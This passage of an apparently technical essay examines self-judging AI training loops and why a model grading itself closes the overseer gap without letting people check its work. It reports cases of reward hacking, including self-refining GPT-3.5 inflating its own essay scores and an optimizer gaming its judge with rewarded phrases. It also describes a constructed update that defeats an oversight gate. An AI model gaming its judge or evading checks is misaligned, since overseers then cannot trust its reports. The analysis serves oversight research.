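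The improvement was mainly sharpening, meaning that the model more often gave solutions it could already find. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles it solved in a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

The judge did get better, however, even though DPO had trained the model only to write solutions. Before training, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, which is hardly better than chance. After one round, it accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 100 solutions, but the gain is much larger than the one Yuan and colleagues measured in their judge after two rounds.

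Results on ordinary mathematics were weaker. After self-judging on 20,000 samples from a broad set of reasoning problems, the same model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics benchmark and from 84.5% to 87.4% on another, while its score on GSM8K stayed about the same. Doubling the data to 40,000 pairs brought little or no further improvement. Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge can't reliably spot reasoning that is plausible but flawed, although they couldn't separate this from the effect of differences between the training and test problems.

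### The case where a closed loop nearly matched true labels

Critique and revision did much better with a larger model. This table compares one round of each kind of training on puzzles with two or three people.

| Model | Start | Own verdicts | Critique and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
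| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% in a closed loop and 53.6% with true labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is the only case in the study where a model's own verdicts did about as well as true labels, and it suggests that the gap between the two isn't fixed. If the gap shrinks as models get better at criticising their work, much larger models might not need labels at all for tasks like this one.

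A plausible reason for the trend is that revision can improve a model's solutions. When Gemma 3 4B revised its solutions to 100 puzzles once, it corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right solutions from 59 to 74. Two calls together did better than one, as Christiano and colleagues' key assumption requires, on a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Gemma 3 1B spoiled almost as many solutions as it corrected, so revision barely helped it.

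But the result for the 12-billion-parameter model is less impressive than it looks. Qi and colleagues say that it reached 98.5% of the performance with true labels, but the untrained model was already at 89%. Training with true labels added only 6.1 points, and the closed loop added 5.3. One round of training on the easiest puzzles is also a low standard for comparison. With two stages of true labels, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 53.3%, which is higher than the 12-billion-parameter model scored with the closed loop.

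Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Qwen2.5 7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B, but a closed loop gave it only about 16% of the benefit of true labels. Qi and colleagues say the trend may continue or level off, and four models from two families, tested on one kind of puzzle, aren't enough to tell which.

### Four kinds of anchor

Even these loops had some outside help, because people wrote the grading prompts. When Qi and colleagues tested Gemma 27B as a judge on 60 puzzles, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 90%, depending on which of four prompts they used. They could compare the prompts because they had the true answers.

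A prompt is one of the weakest anchors people can supply. Stronger anchors restore some of what self-judging training loses by leaving out amplification's coordinator and task decomposition.

| Anchor | Example | What comes from outside | Part of amplification that it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed labels | DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | Human grades for a first set of proofs | The trained stand-in for the coordinator |
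| Written principles | Constitutional AI | A list of principles | The coordinator's standards |
| Checkable subtasks | *Grad2Reward* | Criteria for each question | The splitting of the task |
| Rules | Self-trained verification | Worked solutions and a fixed check of final answers | Primitive questions and the overseer's advantage |

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in late 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, so no program can check them. People graded a first set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to predict the grades and point out flaws. A verifier can give the right grade while citing flaws that don't exist, so a second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the flaws are real. *Wu and Raghunathan* describe the meta-verifier as also trained on human feedback. The verifier plays a similar role to $H'$, which learned from $H$'s decisions and then answered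 in $H$'s place. But $H'$ kept learning from $H$ throughout training, whereas a verifier that relies on early grades may later have to judge proofs very different from the ones people graded.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, introduced the name RLAIF. People wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. The model criticised and revised its answers using these principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions. The model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a separate reward model on those choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the principles replaced their labels for harmlessness.

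Written principles record the coordinator's standards once, in a text that training can't change, but training can change how the model reads it. A model might come to treat every refusal as harmless, even when someone urgently needs medical advice. A person coordinating the model's copies could notice this and ask a different question, but a list of principles doesn't provide that check.

*Grad2Reward* makes the standards more specific by giving each question its own list of criteria. For a question about a baby with a fever, one criterion might be whether the answer explains when to see a doctor. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy, checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward depends on the weights of the criteria met. This splits the judging much as $H$ splits a question, since each criterion is easier to assess than the whole answer.

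With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy raised its score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 32.2 to 44.5. About 5 of the 12 points came from another technique, which traces the judge's verdicts back to specific words. Much larger judges did little better, which may be because the criteria were good. A stronger model graded the final test, but it also used lists of criteria, so neither the training nor the test would detect a mistake that no criterion mentions.

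In self-trained verification, the method Wu and Raghunathan propose, the outside help is a worked solution. A model often can't find the flaw in its own attempt, but it may find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Two copies of the model therefore judge the same attempt, and only one sees the solution. Training moves the other copy's verdicts and criticism towards those of the copy that sees the solution. It also rewards the copy without the solution for correctly judging whether the final answer is right, which a fixed check decides.

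This is amplification followed by distillation, applied to the judge. The overseer and the model share the same weights, but the overseer has information the model lacks. The worked solutions also resemble primitive questions, because they are correct regardless of what the model outputs.

The gains are the largest of any method here. Criticism from the trained verifier brought Qwen3-8B to 21.0% on the science questions, compared with 2.1% using its own criticism, and the verifier no longer needed worked solutions at that point. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times as large, solved 8.0% of the same questions without a verifier. Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding the verifier's criticism in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier in their mathematics experiments, but the reward had little effect. They had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so the original might do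 better.

They then trained the policy itself to revise its answers in response to criticism. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier as critic, and to 29.8% with the policy as its own critic. After 20 rounds of revision, the figures were 43.3% and 39.4%. The model could therefore do without worked solutions with a modest loss of accuracy. But both runs still used an answer key to determine the reward, so this doesn't show that the model could do without outside correction.

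The method needs problems that somebody has already solved. It can transfer a judge's skill from those problems to similar ones, but no worked solutions exist for tasks beyond human scale, such as designing a transit system.

### How much anchor is enough

Outside correction during only part of training can work as well as correction throughout, if it comes at the right time. In Qi and colleagues' two-stage experiment, Gemma 3 4B reached 53.3% when true labels guided both stages, and also when it judged its own solutions in the first stage and true labels guided only the second. With the order reversed, it reached at most 48.0%.

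| First stage (2–3 people) | Second stage (4–5 people) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True labels | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

Labels for the first stage therefore added nothing once the second stage had them. This could be because the second-stage puzzles were harder and the judge needed more help with them. But Qi and colleagues also used the easy puzzles in both stages, with true labels only in the second, and reached 53.2%, which suggests that timing matters too. A model that has already learned to give its better solutions more often may produce more correct answers for the labels to reward.

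Outside correction can also restart a stalled loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. New information in each rewrite fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round was enough to restart their progress.

In theory, the share of outside data can even shrink towards zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains in round $s$ on a mixture in which a share $\alpha_s$ of the data comes from outside and the model generates the rest. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of its starting error that remains is

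$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t} (1-\alpha_s).$$

If the share of outside data falls slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds. If it falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16, about half the error remains no matter how long training continues. The error can still approach zero as the share does, but only if the total amount of outside data grows without limit. A constant share gives the earlier calculation, in which a person handles a fixed fraction of the examples.

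The formula assumes that outside data is accurate, covers everything the model needs to learn, and is all equally useful. Real sources of correction vary too much in reliability and coverage to fit that assumption. A proof checker's verdict is almost certain but covers only one step, while a written principle applies to nearly every answer but settles few of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks sources of correction from proof checkers down to a model's own confidence. It reports that stronger sources tend to go with stronger improvement, but presents this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. It concludes that practical systems don't need to run as pure closed loops, but says that "no one has established the exchange rate" that would show how little outside grounding is enough to support a given amount of self-generated training.

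## How the oversight gap disappears when overseer and model are the same

The generation-verification gap measures how much a verifier's scores improve a model's answers on average. The oversight gap concerns whether anyone can rely on the overseer's verdicts. An overseer can do well on one and badly on the other.

To make the oversight gap exact, call an overseer reliable on a question if it ranks the model's better answers above its worse ones, given as many attempts at grading as it needs. For an overseer $O$ and a model $X$, the gap is the share of questions on which $O$ isn't reliable:

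$$\operatorname{gap}_{\text{oversight}}(O, X) = \Pr_q\big[\,O \text{ is unreliable on } X\text{'s answers to } q\,\big].$$

"Better" means better by human standards, even if no person could grade the answers without help. Repeated grading averages out random mistakes, so only persistent ones matter.

In the earlier ceiling example, the judge preferred right answers on 70% of prompts and wrong ones on the other 30%. One round of training raised accuracy from 40% to 47.5%, so the generation-verification gap started at 7.5 points. It shrank to zero during training, but the oversight gap stayed at 30%. A self-judging model that has stopped improving may have no mistakes left, or only mistakes that its judge prefers to the right answers.

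### What each procedure does about the gap

Amplification and debate both try to close the oversight gap, amplification by strengthening the overseer and debate by making the judge's question easier. Either method can fail, but in both the overseer differs from the model, so one can ask whether the overseer is good enough to oversee it.

In self-judging, the overseer $O$ is the model $X$, so checking whether the overseer has kept up with the model compares the model with itself and always gives a yes. This is part of the method's appeal, since a frozen judge can fall behind as the model improves.

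People wanted an overseer because they couldn't assess the model's work themselves. In ordinary training on human feedback, the gap between overseer and model is also the gap between people and model. Self-judging closes the gap between overseer and model without helping people assess the model's work. For example, a planner who couldn't assess the model's design for a transit system before training still can't assess it afterwards.

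Self-judging also removes evidence of how far people have fallen behind the model. Human labelers who can't tell which of two answers is better often disagree with each other, which gives trainers a rough warning that the task has become too hard for people to judge. Self-judging gives no such warning, because nobody compares the model's verdicts with a person's.

### Two loops with the same scores

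Two hypothetical companies each train a model by self-judging. Both models start with half their answers right on every prompt. Judge A, which shares human standards, accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on every prompt. Judge B does the same on 70% of prompts, but on the rest, which are about drug interactions, it accepts 40% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. After each round, each model reproduces the mix of answers that its judge accepted.

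| Round | Answers accepted by either judge | Accuracy with judge A | Accuracy with judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 94.1% | 67.6% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

The acceptance rates match on every prompt, so analyzing them could not show which company has the faulty judge, but a pharmacist could find out by reading a few answers.

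The only difference in the ceiling example is that 40% of answers are right at the start instead of 50%. The acceptance rates are no longer identical on every prompt, but they are even more misleading.

| Round | Accepted where the judge prefers right answers | Accepted where it prefers wrong answers | Accepted overall | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
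| 1 | 62.9% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 74.3% | 70.6% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |

Acceptance approaches 80% on every prompt, while 30% of answers end up wrong. Until the limit, the judge accepts a larger share of answers on the prompts where it prefers wrong ones, because wrong answers were more common there at the start. A developer who looked for problems where the judge rejects the most answers would check the prompts it judges correctly.

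Something similar has happened in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases that its judge rewarded. From the score alone, this looked exactly like real progress. The researchers then spent six rounds refining the prompt of another judge, which assessed code quality, against expert labels for 54 repositories, but this didn't solve the problem.

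*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used human graders to check a model that judged its own work. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each draft and suggested changes. Three graders from a pool of 23 people with humanities backgrounds also scored each draft, without seeing the earlier ones. The model and the people gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round they stayed high while the human scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

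Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each draft on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so shared weights alone didn't cause the inflated scores. When the author and judge had seen different numbers of earlier drafts, the difference between the model's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4's scores were still too high, but human scores for the later drafts rose too. The experiment used now-old models and didn't train them, so it shows that a self-judge can come to overrate its work within a single conversation, but not how fast this happens in training.

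### Judges whose standards drift

A self-judge's standards can change even if the answers it grades don't. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a judge that had to infer what a user wanted, such as a concise reply, and decide whether an answer provided it. Li and colleagues trained each version of the judge on the previous version's output and kept the answers fixed. The judge accepted fewer answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked plausible at every step, and the paper calls the decline "invisible from within the loop".

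They present this as an observation from ongoing work and give no figures, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how often or how fast. They also say information theory predicts the drift, but the limit on information in a closed loop doesn't determine which way a judge will drift. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge became more lenient.

A judge that became uniformly stricter might do little harm at first, because self-judging uses the order of a model's answers to each prompt, and lowering every score by one point leaves that order unchanged. The harm begins when most answers get the same score, or when one criterion starts to outweigh another. For example, a judge that gives concision more and more weight may start to rank a short wrong answer above a longer right one.

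### Rewards that reinforce confident mistakes

If a model's confidence helps determine its reward, its most confident mistakes can do the most damage. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* by comparing the rewards a model gave itself with those an answer key would have given.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. Ten give the same wrong result, four are right, and two give other wrong results. A majority vote rewards the ten and denies a reward to the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the model were more confident and gave the same wrong result 14 times and the right one twice, all 16 rewards would be wrong. When the majority is right, every reward is correct.

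In a controlled experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 375,000 arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards and introduced each kind of error separately. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying rewards more closely to the model's own predictions helped when its most common answer was right and hurt when that answer was wrong.

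They also compared several rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two models pooling their answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

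Training with a model as judge, which Tan and colleagues class as self-rewarding, cut accuracy almost in half. In their arithmetic experiments, the judge's rewards followed the model's confidence less closely than rewards from majority votes did, but they could still follow it closely when the model was wrong. This is one result on one model, so it doesn't show that self-judging usually fails this badly. A judge's verdicts helped on the logic puzzles that Qi and colleagues studied.

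The pooled reward came close to the answer key without labels. It combined the answers of two models, each trained on different questions, and gave less weight to a majority answer when the models were less confident in it. The researchers then merged the two models into one. Neither model set its own rewards alone, so the result suggests that even a little separation between overseer and model can help. But pooling can't correct a mistake that both models make confidently.

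Some failures are easy to spot by reading the model's outputs, even without an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five rewards based on agreement or confidence, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The two that rewarded low entropy (low uncertainty about each next word) made the model repeat itself, and rewarding the probability of an answer made answers too short. Majority voting and one other confidence measure caused a slower decline, which is harder to notice because the answers still look normal.

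### Preference for familiar writing

Several studies have found that models prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those by people and by the other two models, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training to better recognise their own summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also preferred them more, roughly in proportion to the improvement.

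Later work suggests that most of the apparent bias may come from judges guessing on hard questions and happening to pick their own wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. As a control, it replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge chose that just as often. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

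The remaining bias may be greater in larger models. On AlpacaEval, it was close to zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 points for the 7-billion and 11.9 points for the 32-billion version.

A model's general preference for its own writing over other people's matters less in self-judging, because all the candidates are its own. The preference could raise every score without changing which answer wins.

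A preference for familiar text would matter more. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that it explains why models favour their own answers. They found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, which the model finds predictable, no matter who wrote it. A self-judge with this bias would favour the most typical of its own answers, and training would then make those answers even more typical. If a model usually solves a kind of problem by a flawed method, a correct solution could lose because it is unusual.

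### Mistakes that models share

Using a different model as the judge only partly removes the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
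|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

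A judge accepts more of a policy's wrong answers when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 80% of questions correctly, every question has four options, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge accepts 6.7% of the policy's wrong answers ($0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$). If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on HELM, it accepts 12%. The figure is higher if they also tend to fail on the same questions. If the judge is a copy of the policy and always gives the same answer, it accepts 100%.

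*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports a related bias when models grade free-text answers. Nine judge models graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without using an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, scores rose with a model's similarity to the judge, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

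In an experiment with 12 pairs of models, stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones gained more on tasks where the models in a pair differed more. A policy that learns from its own verdicts has little such difference to benefit from.

### When identity would be harmless

The overseer can share weights with the policy without harm if the first judge ranks answers as people would and every round of training preserves this, because every later judge will then rank them that way too. This is an argument by induction, but so is the safety case for amplification, so critics can't reject self-judging merely because it relies on induction.

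There is also evidence that judges should change during training. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that starts with no data. One part sets problems, another solves them, and a judge scores the solutions. All three improved together over ten rounds. When the researchers froze the judge, progress levelled off after three rounds, and the solver finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on tasks without them. They think the solver had improved to the point where the frozen judge could no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones.

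This supports Yuan and colleagues' case against frozen judges, but it doesn't show that the judge and policy can be the same model. *J-Zero* suggests using a single model for all three roles only as future work. A judge that changes can also get worse, so it matters whether anything would reveal a bad change.

In amplification, the person keeps answering new questions with the model's help. If a change makes the model worse at small questions, its answers may conflict with each other or with facts the person can look up. The person can still miss a problem that appears only when the answers are combined. In debate, the opponent has a reason to expose a bad argument, and the judge's standards don't change when one side learns a new trick. But if the judge has a blind spot, both sides may learn to exploit it.

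In self-judging training, only the model evaluates the result of each round. Suppose one round makes it slightly worse at recognising dangerous drug interactions. The same model then grades the next set of answers, and the next round trains it on those mistaken grades. Each round may preserve good judgment, but nothing in the loop tests whether it does.

Self-judging also lacks the stronger overseer that amplification's inductive argument relies on. In the original self-rewarding experiment, $M_2$ could write answers unlike any that $M_1$ had graded.

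### Why good steps can add up to a bad result

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the induction mathematically, using a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update to a system. It proves that if updates can be arbitrary programs and the gate must always reach a decision, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

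The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help, since no gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every update.

This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such updates. But an update can defeat the gate this way only if it can predict the verdict, which may be easier when the policy shares its judge's weights than when the judge is unfamiliar.

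The guarantees return if the gate only has to measure performance within fixed limits, such as on a finite set of tests with a time limit. However, a guarantee about each step doesn't extend to many steps. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the score measured within those limits and lowers the true score.

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and the gate tests it on a fixed set of 100, of which it answers 60. After each update, the model can answer one more tested question but five fewer untested ones, and the gate correctly registers a higher test score. After 20 updates, the model answers 80 of the 100 tested questions but only 520 of the full 1,000.

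Amplification and debate share the weakness that a person can check only part of a model's work, but the person can choose different questions next time. A self-judging model could also vary its questions, but it would still judge the answers by its own standards.

### What an outside audit can detect

An outside party can restore some of the missing comparison by auditing the model at intervals without supplying labels for training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* classifies nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers as work on a similar arrangement, "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which an automatic signal guides improvement while people audit the results and control deployment. There is therefore much less evidence about closed loops, which nobody audits.

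Some audits need only saved copies of the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved versions of a system with different versions of its judge, under the same test conditions. Suppose $M_1$ and $M_3$ each grade both models' answers on a five-point scale:

| Judge | Answers by $M_1$ | Answers by $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| $M_3$ | 4.2 | 4.4 |

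The developer's own records would show a rise from 3.6 to 4.4, because each model graded its own answers. The full table shows that both judges score the newer answers only 0.2 points higher. The other 0.6 points come from the newer model grading more leniently.

This method would have revealed the drift that Li and colleagues observed, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions of the judge make, such as Judge B's error about drug interactions, which was there from the start. Adding more model judges may not help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models grading other models can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment, so their agreement isn't enough to validate them.

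Detecting an error that the overseer and model share requires an outside standard. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human ratings to tell whether a change in scores comes from the system or from its judge. Its main dataset contains 1,498 items that people rated on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model raised scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. Developers who use another company's model as a judge could mistake the effect of such an update for progress in their own system.

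Fixed ratings become less useful as a model changes, because they may not cover the new kinds of mistakes it makes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* suggests keeping old reference tests when adding new ones, and running both on some of the same saved models so the results remain comparable.

Auditors also have to test the judge under the conditions in which it works. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models tended to rate code or an action more favourably when they had just produced it than when it appeared in a new conversation. On a coding test, the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen working solution above a broken one fell from 99% to about 90%. An audit that uses a fixed set of examples would miss this loss and overstate the judge's reliability.

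People who can recognise wrong answers can find a large problem by checking only a few answers. When 30% of answers are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. But if only 1% are wrong, they need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including one.

Audits miss far more when people can't recognise the mistakes. If auditors can spot only one in ten wrong answers, a sample of ten will miss a 30% error rate 74% of the time. If they can't spot any, no sample is large enough. Auditors could have several copies of a model help them check an answer, or judge a debate about it between two models, but then the audit would depend on amplification or debate.
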